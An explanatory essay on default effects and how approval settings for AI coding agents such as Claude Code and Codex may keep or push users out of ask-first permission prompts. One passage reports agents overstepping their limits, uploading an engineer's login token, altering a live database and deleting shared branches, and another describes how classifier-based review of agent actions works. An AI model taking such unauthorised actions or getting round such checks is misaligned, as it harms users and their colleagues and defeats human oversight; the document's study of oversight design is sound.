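# Default Effects and Agent Approval Settings

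## What a default is and what an agent's approval setting decides

A default is the option that applies when a person makes no choice. Anyone who designs a form, a menu or a piece of software must either set a default or force people to choose. Economists and psychologists have studied defaults in pension plans, organ donor registers, privacy settings and bank accounts. They have often found that more people end up with an option when it becomes the default, but they agree much less about why.

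In Behavioral Scientist's *Defaults Are Not the Same by Default*, a decision researcher describes ordering food at Disney World, where kids' meals came by default with juice instead of soda, and with fruit and vegetables instead of french fries. A study found that this change cut the calories consumed by 21 percent, the fat by 44 percent and the sodium by 43 percent. Fruit had been opt-in, meaning that a family had to act to get it, and the new menu made it opt-out, meaning that a family had to act to avoid it. A restaurant could also use what researchers call active choice, in which there is no default and the cashier can't ring up the meal until the parent chooses fruit or fries.

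The default effect is the rise in an option's share that comes from making it the default. In an invented example, 30 of 100 families ask for fruit when fries are the default, and 75 keep the fruit when fruit is the default, so the default effect is 45 percentage points. A default is sticky if most people keep it, as here, and slippery if most people leave it. A sticky default can still have almost no effect. If 74 of the 100 families would have asked for fruit anyway, the effect would be only one percentage point. The number of people who keep a default is therefore weak evidence of its effect unless there is a comparison group that had a different default.

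### What an agent does, and one permission prompt

An AI agent is a language model that software connects to tools, so that its output can trigger actions as well as display text. Two prominent examples are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which programmers use to write and run code. The user describes a task, and the model proposes an action, such as opening a file or running a command. The software carries out the action and returns the result to the model, which then proposes the next action. If the user has connected an outside account, the agent can also post messages or change records there.

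These actions have consequences outside the conversation. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes several cases from the company's internal log of agents overstepping. One agent uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster. Another tried to change the structure of a live database. A third agent, asked to "clean up old branches", listed the branches on the shared server, picked out those that matched a pattern, and issued a command to delete them. Branches are parallel versions of a project's code, some stored on one developer's machine and others on a server the whole team uses, and the user may have meant only the local ones.

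Suppose the same request comes up in Claude Code's Manual mode, in which the software stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. The agent proposes the delete command. Claude Code checks it against the user's existing rules, finds none that covers it, and displays the command with a choice to approve or refuse. A request to approve or refuse one action of an agent is called a permission prompt. The task pauses until the user answers. If the user approves, the server loses the branches, perhaps including a colleague's unfinished work. If the user refuses, the branches stay, and the user can explain which ones the request was about.

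Prompts on connected accounts work much the same way. According to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, a card describes the app and the proposed action, which the user can decline or allow once.

Approving or refusing the branch deletion takes about the same effort, a keystroke or a click. Knowing which answer is right takes much more, because the user has to read the pattern, work out which branches it matches and remember who owns them. Each prompt is also close to an active choice, since the work cannot continue until the user answers. A setting that requires approval first is therefore an unusual default, because it produces a series of active choices.

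### The usual range of settings

The approval setting decides which actions need a person's permission first. It works alongside a sandbox, which enforces limits on what the agent can reach. In OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the sandbox controls where the agent can write and whether it can use the network, while the approval policy determines when it must stop and ask. An agent that never asks can still be fairly safe if its sandbox lets it only read files, and OpenAI lists that combination for automated runs.

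Products give their settings different names, but most of them fall into four groups.

| Setting | Who checks an action before it runs | In Claude Code | In Codex and ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask each time | The user | Manual mode | "Ask for approval", for actions beyond the workspace |
| Standing grant | Nobody, once a rule covers the action | Allow rules, "don't ask again" | Command rules |
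| Automated review | A second model | Auto mode | Auto-review, or "Approve for me" |
| Bypass mode | Nobody | `bypassPermissions` | Full access |

Even in Manual mode, the "ask each time" setting, Claude Code reads files in the project folder and runs read-only commands without asking for approval.

A standing grant is a rule that approves a class of future actions, and how broad the rule is matters more than whether one exists. A rule that lets the agent run one project's tests permits little, but one that lets it run any command beginning with `python` permits nearly everything, because a Python script can do whatever the user's account can do. OpenAI's *Auto-review* advises precise rules for this reason, and Claude Code suspends broad ones whenever automated review is on. Wang, Li and Tian, security researchers at UCLA, note in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction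 Problem* (2026) that permissions also widen over time with each "always allow" click, and that no product they examined had a principled way of narrowing them again.

Under automated review, a model checks the agent's actions in place of the user and blocks those it rates as risky. Claude Code's version allows file reads and edits inside the project folder and sends most other actions to a classifier, a second model that allows or blocks them. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they cannot sway the decision. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for permission. Codex's reviewer checks only requests that would otherwise go to the user. It denies those it rates as critical risks and requires evidence that the user authorized those it rates as high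 risks. Anthropic and OpenAI both warn that their reviewers make mistakes.

In bypass mode, the agent acts without permission prompts or any substitute check. Claude Code keeps a few exceptions, such as a prompt before certain sweeping deletions, but the user can turn that prompt off too. The Codex version can also remove the sandbox. Its command-line flag is `--dangerously-bypass-approvals-and-sandbox` (alias `--yolo`), which OpenAI marks "not recommended".

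### Where leading products start their users

A cautious default is an approval setting that makes the agent ask before it acts, unless the user changes the setting. Claude Code no longer has one for most people. According to Anthropic's documentation as of 2 December 2026, interactive sessions in a terminal or in the code editor VS Code start in auto mode by default on every plan, from version 2.1.283. Manual mode was the default until August 2026, when the company began moving subscribers to auto mode, as it announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Some sessions still start in Manual mode, including those of organisations on the configuration for US health-privacy law. People who had already chosen another mode keep it, though some are asked once whether to switch.

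Codex's default approval setting is nearer the cautious end. On 3 September 2026, *权限*, the Chinese edition of OpenAI's permissions page, recommended "Ask for approval" for most tasks. In that mode the agent edits files and runs routine commands inside the current workspace without asking, but stops before using the internet or going outside the workspace. The English documentation of 7 June 2026 describes the same arrangement as Codex's default and adds that requests go to the user unless someone routes them to the automated reviewer. OpenAI lets routine work through to reduce approval fatigue, the tendency to stop looking closely at prompts after too many of them.

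The ChatGPT agents that organisations build for their own staff have a third arrangement. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (copy of 3 June 2026), actions that can write or change data require human approval by default, but whoever builds the agent can change that setting.

So "ask first" covers quite different amounts of asking. Codex's default is cautious at the edge of the workspace and permissive inside it, while a workspace agent's default depends on whether an action changes anything. Wang and colleagues found some form of runtime approval in 15 of the 21 agent products they surveyed in April 2026, but that count doesn't show how many turn it on by default. They also found no product that relied on a model to check actions against the user's intent. That looks doubtful even for April, since Anthropic had described such a classifier in March, and it is not true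 now.

### Three explanations for keeping a default

Inertia means staying with a default without having made a decision, through inattention or postponement. For example, one employee may never have opened the letter about the pension plan, while another means to deal with it next month.

Implied endorsement means reading the default as advice from whoever set it. A parent may take the fruit on the menu as a sign of what the restaurant thinks children should eat, and a new user may take an ask-first setting as the manufacturer's view of how much to trust the agent. People who keep a default for this reason have thought about the choice, and they keep it partly because they trust whoever set it.

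Effort cost is the time and thought an option requires. Part of it is mechanical, such as the clicks or forms it takes to switch. The rest is figuring out which option is better, which can take a lot of work even when switching takes one click.

Inertia and the effort of switching are easy to confuse, and Behavioral Scientist combines them in a framework with three channels: endorsement, ease and endowment (reluctance to give up an option that already feels like one's own). "Ease" there means that staying is easier than switching, which describes both the employee who never opened the letter and the one who read it, looked at the forms and decided they were not worth an afternoon. But the first employee made no decision, which is inertia, while the second weighed the effort and decided against switching. Shorter forms should influence the second employee but not the first, who has not seen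 them. A deadline, or a colleague who brings the subject up, might prompt the first to act without changing the second's decision.

### A default that interrupts

The question for agents is which of these three would keep users in a cautious default and which would move them out of it. Research on other defaults does not transfer directly, because staying in an agent's cautious default feels different. An employee who keeps the pension default can forget the plan exists while payroll deducts the contribution, but an agent user who keeps the cautious default gets approval prompts all day. Wang and colleagues estimate that a single instruction to reorganise a program's login code can trigger dozens of prompts, one for each file write, command and call to an outside service. Their estimate is more an illustration than a measurement, but Anthropic likewise writes of "dozens or hundreds" of security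 decisions a day.

Effort therefore favors leaving the default for an agent user, rather than staying with it as it does for a saver. The saver needs to make an effort only to leave, while the agent user makes a small effort at every prompt by staying and may need almost none to leave. In Claude Code, a user cycles between modes with a keyboard shortcut, and moving into auto mode brings up no confirmation. The manufacturer also decides how much effort leaving takes. In the ChatGPT desktop app, automated review and full access do not appear in the permissions menu until the user has turned them on in the settings, and turning them on does not select them.

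Inertia's role is harder to determine. Inertia keeps a default in place when nothing brings the setting to the user's attention, and an approval prompt usually draws attention to the command instead. A user could approve commands for months without thinking about the setting. Some prompts now do mention it. For shell commands in Manual mode, Claude Code adds the answer "Yes, and switch to auto mode", which lets the user change the setting from the prompt itself. That option also complicates implied endorsement, because a user might reasonably read an ask-first default as advice to be careful, and then find the same company offering to stop asking.

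Users can also weaken the cautious default without changing it, which they can't do with a pension plan's default. A user who tires of prompts can add standing grants one at a time until the agent seldom has to ask, or can keep every prompt and stop reading them. A count of people who kept the default would include both users, though neither would be getting much protection from it.

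## How large default effects are and how widely they vary

The best-known estimate of the size of default effects comes from *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019), a meta-analysis that pooled the results of studies presenting the same choice as opt-in to some people and opt-out to others. It covers 58 such comparisons from 35 articles found by May 2017, with 73,675 participants in all. The smallest comparison had 51 participants, and the largest, a trial among customers of a German energy supplier, had 41,952.

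Some studies recorded a yes-or-no choice and others an amount, such as money donated. The researchers put the results on one scale using Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. The average effect was 0.68, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.53 to 0.83. It fell only to 0.63 when they accounted for several results coming from the same article. In the 38 comparisons with a yes-or-no outcome, the opt-out version raised the share of people who ended up with the option by an average of 27 percentage points.

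Those 27 points are an absolute difference. In a plain-language summary, Columbia Business School described the same result as people choosing the option "27 percent more often", which would be a much smaller effect. If 30 percent of people choose an option under opt-in, 27 percent more is 38 percent, while 27 points more is 57 percent.

The gain in percentage points also depends on how many people already choose the option. Under the formula that the researchers used for yes-or-no outcomes, an effect of 0.68 raises an option's share from 30 percent to about 63 percent, but from 5 percent to only about 29 percent. An option that starts at 90 percent can gain at most ten points.

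### How much the results differ

Of the 58 comparisons, 46 found a statistically significant effect in the expected direction, ten found no significant effect, and two found a significant effect in the opposite direction. Chance explains very little of this spread. I², the share of the variation between results not due to sampling error, was about 98 percent. Very large studies push that figure up, but it was still 93 percent without the comparisons that had more than 1,000 people. Nearly two-thirds of the variation was between studies in the same article, so the same team could get quite different effects from one study to the next.

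The confidence interval of 0.53 to 0.83 describes only the average effect, so it is a poor guide to the effect of any single new default. A rough calculation from that interval gives a standard deviation of a little below 0.6 for the true effects. If those effects follow a bell curve, 95 percent of them lie between about −0.4 and 1.8, and roughly one default in ten makes people less likely to choose the preselected option.

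Jachimowicz and colleagues could explain only a little of this variation. Defaults had larger effects on purchasing decisions and probably smaller ones on environmental decisions, perhaps because people hold environmental preferences more strongly. Effects did not differ detectably between laboratory and field studies, between studies in the United States and elsewhere, or between studies with and without real money at stake. With all these characteristics in the model, I² was still 93.5 percent.

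### What the ratings of endorsement, ease and endowment show

The researchers also tested whether defaults work better when they operate through endorsement, ease or endowment. Few of the original studies had measured any of these, so two trained coders from outside the author team read each study and estimated them. On a scale from 0 to 2, the coders rated how much participants probably saw the default as a favorable recommendation (endorsement) and how difficult it was to leave the default (ease). They coded endowment as yes or no, depending on whether participants probably felt that they already had the default option. The coders agreed moderately well on endorsement and ease, and better on endowment.

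Default effects were 0.32 standard deviations larger for each additional point in the endorsement rating, and 0.31 larger when endowment was present. The estimate for ease, −0.05, was indistinguishable from zero. The endorsement and endowment results barely reached statistical significance (p = 0.038 and p = 0.044), and endowment was not significant (p = 0.081) under a method that better accounts for multiple results from the same study.

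This is weak evidence about causes because nobody randomly assigned studies to have an endorsing default. A researcher who picks a default that looks like advice may also pick a topic on which participants have no firm opinion, and that alone could make the default more effective. The coders also had to guess what participants were thinking, and random errors in such guesses tend to hide real relationships.

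The result for ease is especially hard to interpret. The studies in the collection hardly varied how difficult it was to leave the default, so comparing them can't reveal much about what effort does. Governments sometimes vary the difficulty a great deal. Chile, for example, once replaced a check box with a notarized statement as the way to opt out of organ donation. Some evidence from elsewhere suggests that effort matters. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* pools 184 results on interventions that add or remove friction, including some that aren't defaults. Those that worked through effort had the largest average effect, 0.52 against 0.28 overall.

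The ease rating also covered only the mechanical part of effort. The coders didn't rate inertia, so the analysis doesn't show whether people kept a default without ever deciding. Experiments that change one cause at a time are better evidence on these questions.

### The dispute over nudges, and what survives for defaults

Defaults are one kind of nudge, a change in how a choice is presented that leaves every option open. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2021) pooled more than 200 studies and reported an average effect size of 0.45, later corrected to 0.43. Defaults had the largest effect of the nine techniques compared, at 0.62.

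Mertens and colleagues' data also showed signs of publication bias, the tendency for successful results to reach print more often than failures. In a small study only a large effect is statistically significant, so if journals favor significant results, the small studies they publish will report unusually large effects, which is the pattern Mertens and colleagues saw. Their average fell to 0.31 when they assumed moderate bias and nearly to zero when they assumed severe bias. They thought the data only partly supported the severe case, and they kept their conclusion that nudges work.

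Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) disagreed in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*. They reanalyzed the data with a method that combines several models of publication bias and gives the most weight to those that predict the data best. Their averages, in Cohen's d, are below.

| Type of nudge | No correction | Corrected, all results | Corrected, most precise result per study |
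|---|---|---|---|
| All nudges | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Structure (arranging the options, including defaults) | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Information (such as labels and social comparisons) | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Assistance (such as reminders and commitments) | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

For information and assistance nudges, the evidence favored an average effect of zero. For structure nudges it was inconclusive, with a plausible range for the corrected average from zero to more than 0.4. Maier and his co-authors later wrote in Bayesian Spectacles' *Rejoinder* that they would now title their letter "No Overall Evidence", because an average near zero doesn't mean that every nudge fails. They estimated that 21.5 percent of nudge effects in academic studies are larger than 0.3 after correction.

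Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, applied three other corrections to the same data and got averages between −0.01 and 0.08. They allowed for a few exceptions but named only defaults, citing the 2019 meta-analysis.

That exception has some support. Jachimowicz and colleagues had checked for publication bias with trim and fill, a method that estimates which studies are missing from a lopsided collection and adds them back. It added eight studies with large effects, which raised the average from 0.68 to 0.80. Szaszi and colleagues applied the same method to nudges in general and got 0.08. So the studies of defaults don't seem to have the gap that lowered the estimate for other nudges. But such tests are unreliable when results vary this much, as Jachimowicz and colleagues warned about one of their own tests. There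 is good reason to think that defaults work better than labels or reminders. Still, neither of the 2022 letters gives a corrected estimate for defaults alone, and the figure of 0.68 has not been through the kind of correction that sharply lowered the average for nudges.

Other critics think the debate should not be about the average. Joe, Leif and Uri (2022), in *Meaningless Means #1*, a post on the blog Data Colada, looked up the largest and smallest food effects in the Mertens collection. The largest came from a cafeteria where customers ate more pasta on days when the portions were bigger, and the smallest from a menu that listed vegetarian dishes in their own section. A restaurant owner would learn nothing about either effect from an average of the two. They also suggest that publication bias may understate default effects, because researchers may not bother to test an effect that everyone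 already expects.

Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) fairly criticizes the correction models for assuming that true effects follow a symmetric bell curve. Under that assumption, an average near zero implies that nearly half of all nudges backfire. Because about 91 percent of the effects in the collection are positive, it also implies that most of those failures went unpublished. A lopsided distribution, with many effects near zero and a few large ones, would fit the data too. The post's more encouraging averages, 0.26 and 0.44, are less persuasive because they include only positive effects, and the positive half of any bell curve has a positive average even if the curve is centered on zero.

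More recent syntheses have not found reliable evidence that nudges work as a group. Stehlík (2025), in *Signal vs. Noise*, describes a meta-analysis of 14 earlier meta-analyses, covering more than 1,600 studies and about 30 million participants. It found a small positive average effect that was statistically indistinguishable from zero after correction, and no reliable way to identify the contexts in which nudges succeed. *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change* (Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for climate interventions without financial incentives. Both cover broad groups of interventions, so they provide little evidence about defaults in particular. Faunalytics' *Changing The Default Choice Should Be The Default Nudge* describes a narrower review of attempts to reduce meat eating in restaurants and canteens,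 which found that changing the default worked and that no other type of nudge did.

### Time to decide, and noticing the default

Some of the variation may come from how long people have to decide. *The Limits of Defaults* (White, Jiang and Albarracín, 2021) reports four experiments on donations. In the first, 122 people recruited online earned a ten-cent bonus and chose whether to give it to a children's cancer charity. Half had to click on a smiley face to donate, and the other half had to click on it to keep the money. The researchers recorded how long each person took in this experiment and controlled the time in the later ones, giving some participants only two seconds. When people decided quickly, more of them donated if donating was the default. When they had longer, the default made little or no difference. The pattern held even for participants who didn't know their time was limited.

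Two earlier experiments by other researchers found that decision time made no difference, but White and colleagues argue that neither included a short enough decision. The ten earlier studies they list only partly fit their theory. All three studies of quick decisions found a default effect, but so did two of the seven studies of slow ones, including one on enrollment in a retirement plan. It is also unclear how far the result extends to other nudges. According to *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a 2026 article on self-regulation, people are about as susceptible to nudges when they deliberate as when they act automatically, and a nudge's effect depends on whether they already wanted the option.

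Alma Economics' *Research into Potentially Harmful Online Choice Architecture* (2024), a study for the UK's Department for Business and Trade, found defaults on nearly half of 558 popular shopping sites and apps. About 64 percent of those defaults were cheaper than the alternatives or similar in price. The researchers also tested 5,889 people on a mock shopping site. Some had to choose a delivery option or a protection plan for themselves, while others found the more expensive one already selected. Preselection made people 60 percent more likely to end up with the more expensive plan and 70 percent more likely to end up with the more expensive delivery.

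These percentages are relative, so a 60 percent increase could be a rise from 10 to 16 percent of shoppers, or from 40 to 64 percent. They also compare a default with an active choice, while the 27-point average compares opt-out with opt-in, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

Another group saw the expensive option styled to look preselected when it wasn't. This didn't change what they chose, so visual prominence alone was apparently not enough. Shoppers who noticed a default were 31 percent less likely to choose the expensive option than those who didn't. The researchers didn't control who noticed, so this may only show that careful shoppers both spot defaults and avoid paying extra.

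### What to expect in a new setting

The direction of an untested default's effect is easier to predict than its size. About four in five of the comparisons in the 2019 meta-analysis showed a clear effect in the expected direction, and only two showed a clear reversal. More people will therefore probably use an ask-first approval setting if it is the default than if they have to turn it on.

The size is much harder to predict. The search for that meta-analysis ended in 2017, before there were coding agents to study, and its average comes from choices such as insurance, vaccination and green electricity. The known variation gives some reason to expect a smaller effect for agents. A user can reconsider the approval setting on any working day, without the time pressure that strengthened defaults in the donation experiments. A user who gets permission prompts all day is also more likely to notice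 the default than a shopper hurrying through a checkout. Both points extrapolate from very different choices, and either could be wrong.

An agent's manufacturer could measure the default effect directly by randomly assigning new users to an ask-first default, an automated-review default, or a group that must choose between the two. Jachimowicz and colleagues recommend including a group like the third in future studies because it shows what people choose when nothing is preselected. If nearly everyone in that group picked automated review, an ask-first default would go against what most users want, and the average effect from earlier studies would be a poor guide to how many would keep it.

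## Effort costs of leaving a default and of staying in it

An ask-first setting takes effort at every prompt, so whether a user keeps it depends on how much effort that takes, how hard it is to switch, and how much harm the prompts prevent.

### One switch, many prompts

Suppose a user gets n prompts a day and spends c seconds on each. Switching to a looser setting takes k seconds, once. The looser setting also lets through some problems that the prompts would have stopped, such as a deleted branch that someone has to restore. Dealing with these problems takes an average of r seconds a day.

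The user spends time on approval prompts now, while the trouble comes later. People often give more weight to costs and benefits that come now than to those that come later, which economists call present bias. They model it by multiplying all later costs and benefits by a number, β (beta). A person with β = 1 has no present bias. For a person with β = 0.7, an hour of trouble next week weighs as much as 42 minutes of trouble today.

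A user who looks one day ahead leaves the ask-first setting when

c·n − β·r > k

Suppose, for illustration, that a user gets 60 prompts a day and spends 6 seconds on each, so staying takes 360 seconds a day, while switching takes 30 seconds. Without present bias, the user leaves if r is below 330 seconds a day. With β = 0.7, the user leaves if r is below about 471. When r is between those two figures, the user leaves the cautious setting only because of present bias.

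If a typical accident wastes eight hours of work, an r of 330 seconds a day equals one extra accident every 87 working days, and an r of 471 seconds equals one every 61. The biased user therefore puts up with about 40 percent more of these accidents.

The same arithmetic applies to a user who starts in the looser setting and considers moving to ask-first. That user would spend 30 seconds switching and 360 seconds on today's prompts to avoid later trouble.

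| | No present bias (β = 1) | β = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves ask-first if r is below | 330 seconds a day | 471 seconds a day |
| Moves to ask-first if r is above | 390 seconds a day | 557 seconds a day |

The default affects only users whose r lies between the values in the two rows, because they keep whichever setting they started with. That range is 60 seconds wide without present bias and 86 seconds wide with it. If the effort of switching were the only reason people kept the default, the default effect for approval settings would be small. A large effect would need another cause, such as users never thinking about the setting or taking the default as advice.

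Present bias also affects the decision much less when the user takes a longer view. Someone who compares 20 working days in each setting leaves the cautious one if r is below about 359 seconds without present bias, or about 366 with β = 0.7. The thresholds are close because most of the prompts lie in the future, so the user discounts them along with the accidents. Present bias pushes people out of the cautious setting mainly when they decide in the middle of a task, while facing that day's prompts. Many users probably do decide that way, but the model can't establish this.

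Another weakness is that c and r are not independent. A user who reads each command carefully might need 30 seconds per prompt, or half an hour a day, and would catch more mistakes. If the user instead approves everything unread, the prompts take little time but prevent nothing, so r is close to zero and the user loses no safety by switching.

### The same bias in a savings plan

For an employee choosing a pension contribution, the timing is reversed. Working out a sensible rate and filling in the form might take an hour now, and the gain comes years later. Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani (2018) describe this problem in *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?*, using an argument that the economists Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin published in 1999. If v is the later reward, c now stands for the effort of switching, and β is the discount on anything that happens later than today, then acting today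 is worth βv − c and planning to act on a later day is worth βv − βc. The reward is discounted in both cases, but the effort is discounted only if the employee puts it off.

With β = 0.7, an hour of effort tomorrow feels like 42 minutes today, so waiting seems to save 18 minutes. Waiting also loses one day of the later benefit, which is discounted by the same factor, so the employee waits whenever that day's benefit is worth less than about 26 minutes of effort. The comparison is the same the next day, so the employee waits again. Over the years, the employee can lose benefits worth far more than an hour of effort without ever deciding to accept that total loss.

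How long employees put off leaving a default depends on whether they foresee their own present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to immediate costs and benefits. O'Donoghue and Rabin call people naive if they expect to be free of this bias in future. A naive employee believes they will make the change tomorrow, while a sophisticated one knows they will want to wait again tomorrow and so has a reason to act now.

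Present bias thus keeps savers in a default, because the effort of leaving comes first, and pushes agent users out of one.

### The Afghan savings experiment

Blumenstock and his co-authors tested this explanation of saving, along with competing ones, at Roshan, then Afghanistan's largest mobile phone operator. The company paid its staff through their phones, and the researchers helped it add a savings account that took contributions straight from salary. The study covered 949 employees, including managers, engineers, security guards and janitors.

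The researchers randomly assigned each employee to a default contribution of either 0 or 5 percent of salary. Employees could choose any rate from 0 to 10 percent and could change it at any time by telling the human resources department in person, by phone, by email or by text. Separately, the company matched none of the savings for a third of employees, 25 percent for another third, and 50 percent for the rest. Employees who withdrew money within the first six months lost the match but kept their own savings.

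After two months, 28 percent of those with the 0 percent default were contributing, compared with 68 percent of those with the 5 percent default.

| Company match | Default of 0 percent | Default of 5 percent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 48% |
| 25 percent | 27% | 71% |
| 50 percent | 57% | 86% |

Blumenstock and colleagues equate the default's effect on participation with that of a 50 percent match, which is a rounded figure. Without any match, the default raised participation to 48 percent, between the rates achieved by the 25 percent and 50 percent matches. Linear interpolation between those rates puts the equivalent match at a little over 40 percent. A 25 percent match was enough to equal the default's effect on the average amount saved. The researchers estimate that achieving the same participation through matching would have cost the company about $88 per employee.

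Of the 949 employees, 459 changed their rate at some point, mostly in the first three weeks. The large gap therefore arose among people who were able to switch. The researchers then tried to find out why the others had not changed theirs.

The experiment's design ruled out implied endorsement as far as possible. Staff knew that a lottery had set their default, so they had no reason to read it as the company's advice. Only 6 of 472 employees who could have moved to the 5 percent rate did so, and most of those who opted in went to the maximum of 10 percent. The results provide little evidence about workplaces where the employer chooses the default.

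They had also made switching as easy as they could. In a survey partway through, 87 percent of employees said they fully understood the account, and over 70 percent knew that they could change their rate by calling human resources. A sizable minority may not have known how, so the mechanical explanation is weak here but not ruled out.

To test inattention, the researchers phoned a random half of the staff each month with questions about their finances, and texted a random group their current rate and the number to call to change it. They also looked at how people responded to seeing their first reduced paycheck. Finally, they offered a phone consultation to a random half. Someone from human resources would answer questions, work out what the employee would accumulate at different rates, and change the rate during the call. The researchers counted changes made on the day of each event or the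 day after.

| Event | Explanation it bears on | Employees who changed their rate |
|---|---|---|
| First payday | Inattention | 22 of 943 (2.3%) |
| Phone survey | Inattention | 3 of 441 (0.7%) |
| Text reminder | Inattention | 6 of 224 (2.7%) |
| Offer of a consultation | Cost of working out a plan | 54 of 469 (11.5%) |

Reminding employees had almost no effect, but helping them think through the decision had some. Of the 54 employees who switched after the consultation, 47 had asked for help with the calculations, and 49 raised their contributions. But employees chose whether to ask for that help, and those already inclined to switch may have been more likely to ask. The consultation also let employees change their rate during the call, while the text message required them to make a separate call, so some of the consultation's advantage could come from convenience.

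The researchers measured present bias (β) by having employees choose between real payments on different dates. Employees at the ninetieth percentile of β (1.36) were 9 percentage points less likely to still be at the default after two months than those at the tenth (0.67). The link held after controlling for salary, education, savings and general discounting of the future, but β explained less than 1 percent of the variation in who stayed.

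The researchers also randomly offered employees either an immediate consultation or one a week later. Present-biased people should prefer the delayed consultation because it puts off the mental effort. Overall, 73 percent accepted the immediate offer and 79 percent the delayed one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The delay raised acceptance by about 18 percentage points more among employees with β below 1 than among the others. That estimate shrank to 12 points and lost statistical significance once the researchers let the effect of the delay vary with salary, education and other traits. They treat the result as support for their measure of β, which seems reasonable.

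Blumenstock and colleagues conclude that present bias and the mental effort of comparing savings plans explain much of the default effect. The consultation shows that the effort of thinking keeps some people in the default. Yet even this costly treatment led only about one employee in nine to switch, and most of those who had kept the default still kept it. The researchers also concede that they cannot rule out one form of loss aversion, in which people quickly come to see whatever they were given as normal and feel any move from it as a loss.

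The end of the trial gave stronger evidence that many non-savers had never really decided against saving. The company dropped all matching and asked every employee to choose whether to go on contributing, with nothing preselected. Among those who had started with a 0 percent default and no match, 34 percent chose to save, although only 11 of 161 had changed their rate at any time in the previous six months. Employees made this choice in a final face-to-face survey, so some may have said yes to please the interviewer, but the difference is still large. Those who had started with the 5 percent default were 10 percentage points more likely to choose saving than those who had started at zero, apparently because they had learned that they could afford it.

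The β of 0.7 in the worked example is close to the tenth percentile in this sample, and only about 41 percent of the employees had a β below 1. If programmers are similar, which nobody has shown, present bias would push a minority of agent users out of an ask-first setting, and the 471-second threshold would apply to a strongly biased user.

### Leaving without finding out

The cost model assumes that users know r. In practice, an agent user has little idea how much trouble the prompts prevent, and finding out would take much longer than changing the setting. In *Rethinking Nudge*, Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar (2020) base their theory on the difference between the mechanical effort of leaving a default and the effort of learning which option is better, which they call information costs. Economists had usually added the two together and assumed that both make a default stickier. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar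 argue that high information costs can make a default slippery, because people who don't know which option is better may still leave based on a guess. They call this uninformed opt-out.

In one numerical example, people can have Low or High protection, such as a narrow or a broad warranty. Low is worth 0 to everyone. High is worth −10 to the 60 percent of people who would be paying for protection they don't need, and 20 to the other 40 percent. Leaving either default lowers a person's payoff by 1. People know the 60/40 split but not which group they belong to, and finding out also lowers their payoff.

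For someone who hasn't found out whether High would bring a gain of 20 or a loss of 10, it is worth 2 on average (0.6 × −10 + 0.4 × 20). Under a Low default, leaving has an effort cost of 1, so leaving without learning gives an average net gain of 1. Learning first gives a 40 percent chance of gaining 20 − 1, or 7.6 on average before the effort of learning, which is 6.6 more than leaving without learning. If learning has an effort cost above 6.6, everyone leaves without learning. Under a High default, a similar calculation makes learning worth 5.4.

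| Cost of learning | Who learns | Share leaving the Low default | Share leaving the High default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5.4 | Everyone | 40% | 60% |
| 5.4 to 6.6 | Only people with the Low default | 40% | None |
| Above 6.6 | Nobody | 100% | None |

As learning takes more effort, more people leave the Low default and fewer leave the High default. Which default people tend to leave depends on what they believe on average. If they wrongly think that 80 percent of people are better off with Low, High looks worth −4 to them, and the pattern reverses. Everyone who hasn't learned then leaves the High default and ends up with −1, when staying would have been worth 2 on average.

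A cautious approval setting corresponds to High protection, so users can make the same mistake with it. As an invented example in the cost model, suppose r is 1,000 seconds a day for the one user in five whose agent works near live databases, and 50 seconds for everyone else. The average is 240 seconds, which is below the 330-second threshold, so users who don't know which group they are in all leave the setting. This is the right decision for four in five of them, but the fifth loses 670 seconds a day.

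Learning which group one belongs to is worth 134 seconds a day (one-fifth of 670) to a user without present bias. If learning takes an hour of reading logs and checking what the agent can reach, the user recovers that hour in about 27 working days, but a user who looks only one day ahead will never investigate. With β = 0.7, the value falls to 74 seconds a day. Present bias therefore makes the user both less likely to investigate and more eager to leave the default.

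Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar correct the usual account of procrastination. They argue that a click takes too little effort to be worth putting off for months, so people must be putting off learning about their options. People who put off learning stay with the default if their uninformed guess favors it, and switch without learning if their guess favors the alternative. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar criticize Blumenstock and colleagues for treating information costs as just another cost of switching.

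The Afghan results do not settle this disagreement. The consultation made information easier to get, and more people left the default, as the usual account predicts. But the same result is consistent with Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar's theory if employees without that information would have guessed that they should stay in the default. Most of those who opted in immediately chose the 10 percent maximum, which might reflect a crude rule of thumb or a sensible response to a 50 percent match.

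Their argument's larger weakness is the lack of evidence that people who leave defaults are uninformed. They point to pension plans, privacy terms and the bank customers who gave up a default that protected them from overdraft fees. In each case the information is hard to get, and many people leave. But we can't tell from high opt-out rates what people knew when they left. The theory shows that uninformed opt-out is possible and when to expect it, but measuring it would require asking people what they understood.

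Agent users seem likely to guess, without good information, that the looser setting is better. Serious mistakes are rare, so most people's early prompts are for harmless requests. If a dangerous command comes up once in 61 working days on average, about 72 percent of users will not see one in their first 20 working days. Those users could reasonably but wrongly conclude that the prompts do nothing.

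Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar also discuss negative opt-out costs, where leaving a default is easier than keeping it. Their example is a firm that offers customers only "Yes" or "Not Now", so customers who decline have to decline again next time. An agent's user is in a similar position when answering permission prompts takes 360 seconds a day and switching settings takes 30 seconds. But the firm repeats its question to wear customers down, while the agent's prompts are themselves the protection, so a manufacturer that removed them would be removing the default.

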